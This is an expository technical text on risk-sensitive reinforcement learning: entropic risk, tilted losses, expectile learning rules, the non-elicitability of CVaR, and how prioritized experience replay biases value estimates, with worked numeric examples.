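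### Exponential weights and the entropic risk measure

For a risk-averse objective, the usual choice is a weight that grows exponentially as payoffs get worse, e^(−βx) with β > 0. Integrating it gives exponential utility, which *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) writes as u(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β. The certain payoff with the same expected utility as a gamble X is

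ρ_β(X) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]

This is the entropic risk measure. It approaches the mean as β goes to zero and the worst payoff as β grows. Risky's entropic value is 2.58 at β = 0.1 and 1.14 at β = 0.2, and it equals Safe's at about β = 0.147.

For small β, the measure is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) uses this expansion to relate the measure to mean–variance objectives. The expansion gives 2.83 for Risky at β = 0.1, which is too high because the variance doesn't reflect how lopsided the gamble is.

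The entropic measure also has a worst-case form. Unlike CVaR's adversary, this one faces no cap but pays for departing from the true probabilities p. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i), divided by β:

ρ_β(X) = min over q of { E_q[X] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) }

To verify this, let q* be the tilted distribution, p_i exp(−βx_i)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking the logarithm of q_i/q*_i and averaging over q gives

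E_q[X] + (1/β) KL(q‖p) = −(1/β) log Z + (1/β) KL(q‖q*)

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at q = q*, and since Z is E[exp(−βX)], the minimum value is the entropic risk measure. On Risky at β = 0.2, the adversary raises the probability of −10 from 5% to 46%. This lowers the mean to −2.50, but the KL penalty adds 3.63, for a total of 1.14.

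Unlike a rank-based measure, the entropic one depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff at β = 0.1 has the same effect as doubling β and then doubling the resulting value, so Risky's value falls from 2.58 to 2.28 while Safe's rises from 2 to 4, and the chooser switches to Safe. Each option's CVaR would double. This is why, as *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, the entropic measure is not a coherent risk measure, whereas CVaR is. In training, changing the units of reward also changes the learner's risk aversion unless β changes too.

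Exponentials also cause numerical problems. Granados and Pacheco trained networks to predict exponentiated returns in CartPole, a simple simulated balancing task. With risk-averse settings, the predictions and gradients shrank almost to zero, and with risk-seeking settings they exploded. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy, but all four did when the network represented the logarithm of the exponentiated return and the gradients were normalized and clipped.

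Reversing the sign of β favors the best outcomes. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the entropic objective this way to help language models explore. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the policy started near an action with a reward of 0.6, while the best action had a reward of 1.0. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, but risk-seeking training with a risk setting of 4 or more found the best action. The method weights gradients of the policy's log-probabilities, so it still follows the entropic objective.

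### Tilted losses

The same idea entered general machine learning as tilted empirical risk minimization, or TERM, which *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) introduced. It replaces the average loss over N examples with

(1/t) log( (1/N) Σ exp(t L_i) )

which is the entropic risk of the losses. The gradient is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(t L_i). Statisticians had long used such exponential tilting to simulate rare events and bound their probabilities. In the fuller account, Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, show that the objective runs from the smallest loss, as t goes to minus infinity, through the mean at t = 0 to the largest loss. For a class of simple models, they prove that a small increase in t from zero reduces the variance of the losses. Their training methods took at most two to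 three times as long as ordinary training in the cases they tried.

Normalizing the weights is harmless over a full data set, but doing it within small batches weakens the tilt. In a batch of one, the normalized weight is always 1, so the tilt disappears. Larger batches retain part of it. With batches of ten plays of Risky at β = 0.2, the average entropic value of a batch is about 1.90, between the true value of 1.14 and the mean of 3.3.

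Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, solve the problem by removing the logarithm. Each example then has the weight exp(tL), whatever else is in the batch. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the average of exp(tL)/t has the same minimizer as the original objective. They tested the method on a stream of points, 90% near one line and 10% near a parallel line four units higher. With t = 0.5, the fitted line moved toward the outliers, and with t = −0.5 it stayed with the majority. The positive tilt needed a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the negative tilt did, because the exponential weights can grow very large.

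Later work has used the tilted loss for other purposes. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) treats tilting as an aid to learning, where the goal is a low mean loss on new data. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) applies the tilted loss to quantum optimization.

### When the weights multiply payoffs

The running estimate v responds differently to weights based on size. If the learner multiplies each update by φ(x), the rule becomes v ← v + ηφ(x)(x − v), and the estimate settles at

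V = E[φ(X)X] / E[φ(X)]

Drawing stored payoffs in proportion to φ(x), without correction, gives the same result. The weight here depends on the payoff, not on the loss (x − v)²/2 that the update reduces, so integrating it doesn't give a utility function. Chew's weighted utility theory, a generalization of expected utility, has the same ratio form.

Actuaries use this formula to set insurance premiums, with claims in place of payoffs. *Log-supermodularity of weight functions and the loading monotonicity of weighted insurance premiums* (2010) traces these weighted premiums to Furman and Zitikis. *Multivariate matrix-exponential affine mixtures and their applications in risk theory* (2022) notes that the premium is at least the mean claim if the weights never decrease as claims grow. Similarly, weights that fall as payoffs rise give a weighted average at or below the mean payoff, so the weighted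 average is always cautious in this limited sense.

With exponential weights, V is the mean under the adversary's tilted probabilities, without the KL charge. It is therefore lower than the entropic value, often by a wide margin:

| β | Share of weight on −10 | Entropic value of Risky | Weighted average | Weighted average if the 4 becomes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.6% | 3.01 | 2.66 | 3.50 |
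| 0.1 | 17.6% | 2.58 | 1.54 | 2.14 |
| 0.2 | 46.4% | 1.14 | −2.50 | −2.71 |
| 0.3 | 77.8% | −0.85 | −6.90 | −7.39 |

At β = 0.1, a chooser who maximizes the entropic value takes Risky, but one who maximizes the weighted average takes Safe. At β = 0.2 and 0.3, raising Risky's good payoff from 4 to 5 lowers its weighted average.

The cause is easier to see in a simpler gamble. With weights exp(−x), an even chance of 0 or 1.5 has a weighted average of 0.274. An even chance of 0 or 3 is plainly better, but its weighted average is 0.142. Raising the prize also reduces its weight, and beyond some point this lowers the average. With a prize of 10, the weighted average falls below 0.0005, so the learner would prefer a guaranteed 0.001. The entropic value, by contrast, rises from 0.492 to 0.645 when the prize goes from 1.5 to 3.

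To find where the reversal starts, differentiate V with respect to one payoff x_j, which has probability p_j:

∂V/∂x_j = (p_j exp(−βx_j)/Z) · [1 − β(x_j − V)]

The first factor is positive, so the bracket determines the sign. Raising x_j lowers the estimate when x_j exceeds V by more than 1/β. With β = 1 and the even chance of 0 or a prize, the estimate peaks at a prize of about 1.28.

The problem cannot occur if all payoffs lie within a range no wider than 1/β. The worst payoff then has at most e (about 2.72) times the weight of the best. For payoffs between −10 and 4, this requires a β of at most 0.071. A larger β will penalize some improvement to some gamble within that range.

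Actuaries have known of this defect for decades. Gerber (1981), in *The Esscher Premium Principle*, presents an example from De Vylder in which a claim is 0, z or 1 with equal probability. A rise in z makes the risk worse for the insurer, so the premium should increase. With weights exp(hx), however, its rate of change at z = 0 is

(2 − (h − 1)e^h) / (2 + e^h)²

which is negative for h above about 1.46. *Loading Monotonicity of Weighted Premiums, and Total Positivity Properties of Weight Functions* (2018) nevertheless recommends a class of weights that includes the exponential ones when claims vary extremely widely. Its theory concerns whether the premium rises with the weighting parameter. That is a different property from rising with the claims, and widely spread claims are the ones most exposed to Gerber's objection.

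Reinforcement learning involves a similar choice when combining the estimated values of several actions. The Boltzmann softmax operator takes their exponentially weighted average. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a replacement, mellowmax, that uses the logarithm of the average of their exponentials. Unlike the softmax average, mellowmax never falls when an action's value rises. *Revisiting the Softmax Bellman Operator* (2018) finds that softmax approaches the maximum faster than mellowmax but reduces overestimation less.

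### Fixed labels and thresholds

Engineers often use a simpler rule that gives every outcome with a certain label, such as "crash," k times the weight of the rest. On a fixed data set with fixed labels, this only changes the mixture of examples, and the model minimizes its average loss on the new mixture. When a policy is learning, however, its accident rate p changes, and so does the share of training that accidents receive:

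kp / (1 + (k − 1)p)

Even if the accident label stays fixed, the implied risk measure changes with the accident rate. At k = 10, accidents make up 34.5% of training when their true rate is 5%, but 20.4% when it falls to 2.5%. By the k-fold formula, the objective is still a blend of the mean and the average accident payoff, but the mean's share rises from 69% to 82%, and the tail covers the worst 2.5% of outcomes instead of the worst 5%.

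The price of an accident changes as well. If the good payoff is g and the accident payoff is b, the estimate falls with p at the rate

k(g − b) / (1 + (k − 1)p)²

The ordinary mean falls at the constant rate g − b as the accident rate p rises. With oversampling, a small rise in p lowers the average by more than this only while p is below 1/(1 + √k), which is about 24% for k = 10. Above that rate, accidents already dominate the oversampled average, so preventing one changes it less than it would change the ordinary mean.

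Suppose a version of Risky has an accident rate of 60%, and a safety device would reduce it to 50% but lower the payoff of each play by 0.5. A risk-neutral chooser gains 1.4 from the lower rate and uses the device. With k = 10, the lower rate raises the estimate by only 0.40, from −9.13 to −8.73, so the learner rejects the device. An engineer who wants each percentage point of accidents to lower the estimate by the same amount can increase the penalty instead of the frequency of accidents in training. If the −10 is scored as −100, each percentage point lowers the estimate by 1.04, whatever the accident rate.

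Labels based on a payoff threshold can also lower a gamble's estimated value when one of its payoffs improves. Suppose every payoff below c = 3 counts ten times. A gamble that pays 2.9 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05 has both payoffs below the threshold, so the extra weights cancel and the estimate is the mean, about 2.26. If the 2.9 improves to 3.1, only the −10 still counts ten times. The estimate drops to −1.42, and the learner switches to Safe.

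The estimate drops because the threshold is above it. A payoff just below 3 pulls the estimate up, and crossing the threshold weakens that pull. If the threshold were below the estimate, a payoff just under it would pull the estimate down, so crossing the threshold would raise the estimate.

Training only on payoffs below c always gives an estimate below c, because the estimate is an average of those payoffs. In the example, the estimate falls from 2.26 to −10 when the other payoff improves past 3. Penalizing each payoff by its shortfall, max(0, c − x), avoids this problem. The expected shortfall below 3 falls from 0.745 to 0.65, correctly reflecting the improvement. CVaR also avoids the problem, because its threshold moves with the payoffs.

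## Weighting by the sign of the prediction error

A learner's own estimate v can also serve as a moving threshold. Payoffs below v produce negative prediction errors, so a learner that takes larger steps after negative errors gives those payoffs extra weight, without needing labels or having to sort a batch. Its estimate settles at an expectile, which is a risk-averse value but generally not CVaR.

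### From unequal steps to an expectile

Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed the standard rule in 2002. As Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the learner uses one of two step sizes:

v ← v + η(1 − κ)(x − v) if x ≥ v

v ← v + η(1 + κ)(x − v) if x < v

The parameter κ lies between −1 and 1. The rule is the ordinary one when κ is zero, and positive values make the learner risk-averse. In multi-step problems, the TD error δ replaces x − v.

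The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes balance:

(1 − κ) E[max(0, X − v)] = (1 + κ) E[max(0, v − X)]

As v rises, the left side falls and the right side grows, so there is only one solution. There, the average surplus equals k = (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times the average shortfall, which defines an expectile. Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove that the estimate converges to this expectile with probability 1 if payoffs are bounded and independent and the learning rates shrink in the usual way. They also show that Gul's economic theory of disappointment aversion assigns options the same value.

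For Risky, the balance is

(1 − κ) × 0.95 × (4 − v) = (1 + κ) × 0.05 × (v + 10)

Setting v = 2 gives 1.9(1 − κ) = 0.6(1 + κ), so κ = 0.52. Negative errors then count 1.52/0.48, or about 3.17, times as much as positive ones. Oversampling the −10 made Risky and Safe tie at the same ratio. At κ = 0.9 the ratio is 19 and Risky's estimate is −3, which equals its CVaR at α = 0.1.

### Why the match ends at three outcomes

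With two possible payoffs, the estimate always lies between them, so the worse payoff always produces a negative error and the better one a positive error. Weighting by sign therefore has the same effect as labeling the worse payoff and counting it k times. With three or more payoffs, a middle payoff can fall on either side of the estimate, depending on the other payoffs.

Suppose a gamble pays 0, 2 or 4 with equal probability and κ = 0.5, so that negative errors count three times as much as positive ones. The estimate settles at (3 × 0 + 2 + 4)/5 = 1.2, and only the 0 is below it and gets the triple weight. If the 4 becomes a 10, the estimate rises to (3 × 0 + 3 × 2 + 10)/7, or about 2.29. The 2 is now below the estimate, so it gets the triple weight too. If only the 0 had triple weight, the estimate would be 2.4.

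The middle payoff has the same rank in both gambles, so no distortion risk measure could change its weight this way. Expectiles are still closely related to the rank rules. Ziegel (2013), in *Coherence and elicitability*, expresses them as a worst case over mixtures of the mean and CVaR. These turn out to be the mixtures produced by counting the worst fraction a of outcomes k times:

expectile = min over a of { λ · mean + (1 − λ) · CVaR_a }, with λ = 1/(1 + (k − 1)a)

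The lowest value comes from tripling the weight on the worst third of outcomes in the first gamble and the worst two thirds in the second. The learner finds the right fraction without searching for it, because that fraction is the probability that a payoff falls below the estimate.

Bellini and colleagues describe the same worst case as a game against an adversary who may pick any one event and multiply its odds by k. This adversary always leaves some weight on the good outcomes, whereas CVaR's adversary can remove all of it.

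The expectile also doesn't fall when a payoff improves, as an estimate based on a fixed payoff threshold can. A payoff's weight changes when it crosses the estimate v, but its error is zero there, so the change in weight has no effect. In the earlier example, the estimate dropped when a payoff of 2.9 improved to 3.1. If negative errors are instead weighted tenfold, the same improvement raises the estimate from −1.55 to −1.42.

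### Other functions of the error

According to Delétang and colleagues, Mihatsch and Neuneier weighted positive and negative prediction errors differently because the entropic risk measure seemed impossible to learn from single payoffs. That measure takes the logarithm of an average, which a single payoff cannot estimate without bias. Weighting the errors differently gives an expectile instead, which, unlike the entropic value, doubles when every payoff doubles.

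*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2013) places the rule in a larger family. The learner applies an increasing function u to the error δ = X − v, where X is the payoff and v is the estimate, and v settles where E[u(X − v)] = 0. If u is linear on each side of zero but steeper below it, v is an expectile. If u(δ) = 1 − exp(−βδ), the condition becomes exp(−βv) = E[exp(−βX)], so v is the entropic measure. This rule therefore learns the entropic measure from single payoffs, although Delétang and colleagues write that no such rule exists for general distributions. Its drawback is that the steps grow exponentially with the size of a disappointment.

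Delétang and colleagues' own rule limits the size of each step by multiplying the error by 2/(1 + exp(βδ)), which is always between 0 and 2. They prove that it yields the entropic measure when payoffs follow a normal distribution. In their tests, it was accurate on normal data and biased on uniform data. The bias can be large for a gamble with a rare disaster. At β = 0.2, the rule gives Risky a value of about 2.57, while the true entropic value is 1.14. A learner using the rule would therefore choose Risky, even though Safe has the higher entropic value.

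### Sign without size

Suppose the learner ignores the size of the error, raising v by ηα after any payoff above it and lowering it by η(1 − α) after any payoff below. Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues use this rule to track quantiles, and the estimate settles at the α-quantile, or VaR. The rule performs gradient descent on a loss equal to α times the error when the error is positive and 1 − α times its size when it is negative. Quantile regression fits a model by minimizing this loss.

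On Risky at α = 0.1, the upward push is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the downward push is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. So the estimate climbs to 4 and the learner takes Risky, even though each downward step is nine times as large as each upward step.

Clipping errors to between −1 and 1, a common way to stabilize training, has a similar effect. An otherwise ordinary learner with clipped errors values Risky at about 3.95, well above its mean of 3.3, because the error from the −10 counts as only −1.

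The next table compares four rules on Risky and on a version in which the −10 is −1,000.

| Step after an error δ, before multiplying by η | Settles at | Risky | Risky with −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ | mean | 3.3 | −46.2 |
| 0.1δ if positive, 1.9δ if negative | expectile, κ = 0.9 | −3 | −498 |
| 1 − exp(−0.2δ) | entropic value, β = 0.2 | 1.14 | −985 |
| 0.1 if positive, −0.9 if negative | VaR, α = 0.1 | 4 | 4 |

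### Why no such rule gives CVaR

CVaR is not among these results, and no other choice of function would produce it, because CVaR is not elicitable. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls a quantity elicitable if some loss function, averaged over outcomes, is lowest exactly when the forecast equals that quantity, whatever the distribution. Squared error is such a loss for the mean, the quantile-regression loss is one for quantiles, and squared error with a heavier penalty on one side is one for expectiles.

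If an elicitable quantity has the same value t for two gambles, it must also have the value t for a coin flip that decides which of them to play. This is because the expected loss on the coin flip is the average of the expected losses on the two gambles, and t minimizes both.

CVaR fails this test. At α = 0.1, Risky has a CVaR of −3, and so does a certain payoff of −3. A coin flip between them pays −10 with probability 0.025, −3 with probability 0.5 and 4 with probability 0.475. Its worst tenth consists of 0.025 from the −10 and 0.075 from the −3, so its CVaR is

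(0.025 × (−10) + 0.075 × (−3)) / 0.1 = −4.75

The expectile at κ = 0.9 passes. It too gives both gambles a value of −3, and at v = −3 the coin flip's surplus, 0.475 × 7, is 19 times its shortfall, 0.025 × 7.

The argument also covers learning rules that are not gradient descent on any loss. Suppose each step depends only on the latest payoff and the current estimate. If the average step is zero at −3 for both gambles, it must also be zero there for the coin flip. The learner can then settle at −3, although the correct value is −4.75. The methods that do optimize CVaR all use something besides a single running estimate, such as a sorted batch or a separate threshold.

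Gneiting proves that CVaR is not elicitable, and Ziegel extends the result to every spectral risk measure except the mean. She also shows that expectiles are the only elicitable measures that are coherent, meaning roughly that they never fall when a payoff improves, scale with the payoffs and never penalize diversification. This makes the expectile the natural risk measure for a learner with a single estimate. Elicitability alone is not enough to justify using a measure, because Gneiting shows that ratios of expectations are also elicitable, including the exponentially weighted average that can fall when a payoff improves.

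### Learning the threshold and the tail together

Estimating VaR alongside CVaR removes the obstacle. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) proves that the two are elicitable as a pair under mild conditions, so a suitable loss on both forecasts is lowest when both are right. Other researchers had conjectured that joint elicitability was impossible. The result extends to mixtures of finitely many CVaRs if the learner also estimates the matching quantiles.

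Luo and Delage (2026), in *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR*, avoid the joint loss because it is not convex and its gradients can be unstable. Their learner keeps a quantile estimate q and a CVaR estimate c, and updates q much faster. For a one-step payoff, q follows the sign rule above, and c follows

c ← c + η(q − max(0, q − x)/α − c)

The target for c comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. On Risky at α = 0.1, q settles at 4. The target is then 4 after a good payoff and 4 − 14/0.1 = −136 after a bad one, which averages to the correct value, −3. Dividing by α makes learning noisy because it raises the target's standard deviation to about 30.5, ten times that of the payoffs.

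An expectile learner needs only one estimate and no division by α, and its update is a small change to Q-learning. *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* (2026) gives an expectile estimator whose error shrinks at the best possible rate, and builds a policy-training algorithm on it.

### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full distribution of possible returns. In one common version, the learner keeps many quantile estimates for each action and updates each estimate with its own ratio of upward to downward step sizes. The unequal steps only spread the estimates across the distribution, and the learner applies no risk preference at this stage.

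With twenty estimates of Risky at levels 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975, the lowest settles at −10 and the other nineteen at 4. Their average is 3.3, the true mean, and the average of the lowest two is −3, the CVaR at α = 0.1. A risk-neutral chooser and a cautious one can therefore use the same estimates. But with only five estimates, at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, all of them settle at 4 and none reflects the −10 outcome.

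Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, choose actions by a weighted sum of the mean and a tail measure such as CVaR, both computed from the learned distribution, and leave the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged. They also describe earlier work with implicit quantile networks, which take the quantile level as an input. In these networks, applying a distortion risk measure amounts to changing how often the agent samples each level when it chooses an action. This is again weighting by rank, but it applies to the agent's estimates rather than to its training experience.

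For a single payoff, this separation gives exact results if the quantiles are accurate and numerous enough. Luo and Delage warn that it can give wrong values when risk is meant to apply at every step of a longer problem.

### Unequal learning in people and animals

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested whether brains learn this way. In a 2012 experiment by Niv and colleagues, which Mahajan and Seymour review, people learned the values of stimuli with equal average rewards but different variances. A model with separate learning rates for positive and negative errors fitted their choices better than a standard model or one with a curved utility function. Participants who were more risk-averse learned faster from negative errors. Brain scans showed prediction-error signals in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and the researchers could recover the learned values from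 these signals.

Shen and colleagues fitted their broader family of rules to people's choices in a sequential investment task. These rules described behavior significantly better than ordinary Q-learning. Their value estimates correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, whereas standard values did not. The fitted curves were consistent with prospect theory, in which people are cautious in some situations and risk-seeking in others, a pattern that a single fixed κ would not capture.

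Bellini and colleagues cite evidence that dopamine affects the balance between learning from positive and negative errors. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, learned more from negative outcomes when off their medication and more from positive outcomes when on it. Bellini and colleagues also connect their learning rule to a 2020 study by Dabney and colleagues, who proposed that dopamine neurons differ in how strongly they respond to positive and negative errors, and so together encode a distribution of rewards. Such distributional learning would not necessarily make an animal cautious, because a balanced average over all the neurons could still give the mean.

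Caution can also enter when people choose, rather than when they learn. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) reanalyzed 792 people's choices in a two-stage task whose reward probabilities drifted over 200 trials. Its model learned symmetrically from good and bad outcomes and applied CVaR only when choosing. It fitted about 40% of participants better than a model based on the mean, and many of these people had an α below 0.2. Part of this caution may be a dislike of unfamiliar options, because the model's measure of risk included uncertainty about the reward probabilities.

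When Gagne and Dayan simulated such cautious choosers and fitted the risk-neutral model to them, the estimated learning rates were too low and the fit implied a habit of repeating earlier choices. Estimates of how people learn from errors therefore depend on the model's assumptions about how they choose.

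## Biased replay of stored transitions

A learner with a replay buffer can also change how often it draws each stored transition. The most common method, prioritized experience replay, favors transitions with large TD errors of either sign. Unless the learner fully corrects for this sampling bias, it gives too much weight to rare extremes, so it undervalues an option with a rare disaster and overvalues one with a rare jackpot. Other methods choose transitions by how bad or risky they were, and these have different effects on the objective.

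### Prioritized experience replay

Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, reasoned that a learner has most to gain from the transitions it currently predicts worst. They draw transition i from the buffer with probability

P(i) = |δ_i|^a / Σ_j |δ_j|^a

where δ_i is the TD error from the last time the learner replayed that transition. They add a small constant to each error so that every transition keeps some chance of selection. At a = 0 all transitions are equally likely, and larger values of a favor large errors more strongly. The learner then multiplies each update by an importance weight

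w_i = (1/(N · P(i)))^b

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer. The correction is complete at b = 1 and absent at b = 0.

Schaul and colleagues acknowledge that prioritization without correction changes the values that the estimates converge to. They set a to 0.6 and gradually raised b from 0.4 to 1 because they hypothesized that bias matters mostly near the end of training. Adding the method to Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks, raised the median score on 57 Atari games from 111% to 128% of human level and made learning about twice as fast.

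These games are a poor test of how the method handles risk. Schaul and colleagues describe them as nearly deterministic and clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping would turn Risky's payoffs into 1 and −1, and Safe's into 1.

Prioritized replay is still in use. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts it to training language models. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses it because a driving agent's risk costs are usually close to zero, and uniform replay would seldom sample the occasional spikes. The driving method raises b to 1 during training, so replaying dangerous moments more often should not leave a lasting bias.

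### The equivalent loss

The expected effect of a transition on the learner is its probability of selection times the step it causes. A factor can therefore move from the sampling to the loss without changing the average update. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2020), in *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay*, turn this into a theorem. Sampling with priorities pr_i and training on a loss L₂ has the same expected gradient as sampling uniformly and training on a loss L₁, if for every transition

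∇L₁(δ_i) = (pr_i/λ) · ∇L₂(δ_i)

where λ is the average priority.

For prioritized replay with squared error, the ordinary gradient has size |δ|. Prioritization multiplies it by |δ|^a, and the correction divides it by |δ|^(ab). The product is |δ|^(1 + a − ab), which is the gradient of a loss proportional to

|δ|^(2 + a − ab)

This result assumes that the stored errors are up to date. With full correction, the power is 2 and the estimate converges to the mean. With less correction, the power exceeds 2 and large errors influence the estimate more than they would influence a mean.

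Suppose a learner values Risky at its mean of 3.3 and starts prioritizing with a = 0.6 and no correction. The −10 now accounts for 23.5% of its draws from Risky instead of 5%, so the estimate falls. As it falls, the errors on the 4s grow and those transitions regain priority. The estimate settles where

0.95 × (4 − v)^1.6 = 0.05 × (v + 10)^1.6

which gives v = 2.08. At that point the −10 accounts for 13.7% of the draws.

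### Rare extremes of either sign

The equivalent loss function is symmetric, so it treats surprising gains and surprising losses the same way. The next table gives the estimates for Risky, its mirror image, and a gamble from an experiment called OutlierBandit.

| Gamble | Mean | a = 0.6, b = 0.4 | a = 0.6, b = 0 | a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky: 4 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 3.3 | 2.56 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
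| Mirror image: −4 (95%) or 10 (5%) | −3.3 | −2.56 | −2.08 | −1.39 |
| OutlierBandit: 0 (99%) or 100 (1%) | 1 | 3.30 | 5.36 | 9.13 |

The learner looks risk-averse on Risky, although without correction it switches to Safe only when a exceeds about 0.64. On the mirror image it is risk-seeking, and would choose the gamble over a certain loss of 3. In OutlierBandit, the gamble is worth 1 on average and the alternative is a certain 2, but the learner's estimate of the gamble is above 2 under all three settings in the table. As a grows without limit, every estimate approaches the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs, which is −3 for Risky, 3 for its mirror image and 50 for the OutlierBandit gamble.

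This rule applies an increasing function u to the prediction error, and u gets steeper as the error moves away from zero in either direction. The expectile rule also applies such a function, but it gives extra weight only to outcomes worse than predicted.

Schaul and colleagues also tried a version that sorts transitions by the size of their errors and gives the transition at rank n a priority of 1/n. They expected it to be more robust because the size of an error affects its priority only through its rank. But this version ranks transitions by error, not by payoff as a distortion risk measure does, and it can exaggerate rare outcomes even more. With their preferred a = 0.7 and no correction, the 1% of transitions with the largest errors receive about 25% of the draws from a large buffer. The OutlierBandit gamble would then be valued at about 25, Risky at −1.70 and its mirror image at +1.70.

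Fujimoto and colleagues remove the bias toward outliers by changing the loss. Their method, LAP, takes steps of constant size for transitions with errors above 1 and samples those transitions in proportion to |δ|^a. Transitions with errors below 1 get ordinary squared-error steps and equal priority. The equivalent loss under uniform sampling never raises the error to a power above 2. LAP outscored prioritized replay on nine of ten Atari games, with an average gain of 53% and a median gain of 25%.

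Training on the equivalent loss with uniform sampling worked as well as LAP on simulated robot-control tasks, so the benefit there came from the loss, not the sampling. On the hardest task, a walking humanoid, the standard algorithm scored about 6,440, prioritized replay 5,630, LAP 7,860, and the equivalent loss 8,270.

A power below 2 has the opposite bias, because it gives rare outcomes too little weight. With a = 0.6, LAP values Risky at about 3.75, which is above Risky's mean, so the bias is in the wrong direction for a learner that should avoid rare disasters.

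### Which action, and which of its outcomes

Prioritized replay makes two choices at once. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, separate them by sorting the buffer into groups of transitions with the same state and action. Let u_i = |δ_i|^a, let s_g be the sum of u_i over group g, and let S be the sum over the whole buffer. The probability of drawing transition i from group g is then

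P(i) = (s_g/S) × (u_i/s_g)

The factor s_g/S determines how often the learner revisits the action, and changing it is between-group reweighting. The factor u_i/s_g determines which of the action's recorded outcomes the learner sees, and changing it is within-group reweighting.

If the learner keeps its values in a table, each entry receives updates only from its own group. Reweighting between groups, which multiplies all of a group's weights by the same number, therefore changes how fast an estimate settles but not its final value, as long as every group keeps receiving updates. For example, drawing every Risky transition twice as often left the estimate at 3.3. Reweighting within a group does change the final value, because it replaces the plain average of the group's targets with a priority-weighted one. Partial correction leaves weights proportional to u_i^(1−b). In networks that share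 parameters between actions, between-group weights can also affect final values.

This distinction explains why prioritized replay can be harmless in a deterministic environment. If an action in a given state always has the same result, its group of transitions contains no rare outcomes to overweight.

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof's method, SAMPLE, keeps only the between-group part. It uses prioritized replay to select a transition, then trains on one drawn at random from the same group. The learner still trains more on surprising actions, but it samples their outcomes in proportion to how often they occur in the buffer.

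In OutlierBandit, with a = 0.6 and b rising from 0.4 to 1, prioritized replay averaged a reward of 1.59 over training. Uniform replay and SAMPLE both averaged 1.97, and all methods had learned to take the certain reward of 2 by the end. The equivalent loss explains most of this pattern. Under that loss, the gamble is worth more than 2 until b reaches about 0.70, halfway through the schedule. A learner that took the gamble in the first half and the certain reward in the second would average 1.5.

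Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also trained with fixed values of a and b. Here are six of their sixteen settings, each with the value the equivalent loss assigns to the gamble. An average return near 2 means the learner nearly always took the certain payoff, and one near 1 means it nearly always gambled.

| a | b | Calculated value of the gamble | Average return with prioritized replay |
|---|---|---|---|
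| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.51 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.00 | 1.71 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.83 | 1.34 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 3.30 | 1.02 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 5.36 | 1.00 |

The returns fall as the calculated value passes 2, which is good evidence that within-group reweighting caused the poor choices. SAMPLE earned between 1.96 and 1.98 at all sixteen settings. At a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the measured training target for the gamble was about 2.4 above the mean of the stored payoffs, close to the calculated 2.3.

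TwoChains is a longer version of the same choice. A safe route gives a reward of 1 after eleven steps, and a risky one gives 80 with probability 0.01 after two steps, for an average of 0.8. At a = 0.6 without correction, prioritized replay averaged 0.81 and SAMPLE averaged 0.95. With full correction, both averaged 0.94. Full correction largely removes the difference between the methods in both environments, so a designer who only wants to maximize the average reward may not need a new replay method.

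In FrozenLake the rare outcome is a large loss. The learner crosses a slippery 8 × 8 grid, moving as intended 99% of the time, and receives +100 at the goal and −300 in a hole. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate that uncorrected prioritized replay at a = 0.6 would lower the target of one action on the best route by about 50. With partial correction that increased during training, prioritized replay reached the goal in 62% of late test episodes, against 86% for uniform replay and 87% for SAMPLE. Putting too much weight on the loss therefore made the learner worse at the task. At a = 0.6, full correction narrowed the gap in average return between SAMPLE and prioritized replay from 21.4 to 1.9, but results varied widely between runs. At a = 1 with full correction, prioritized replay had the higher average, though the difference was within the noise.

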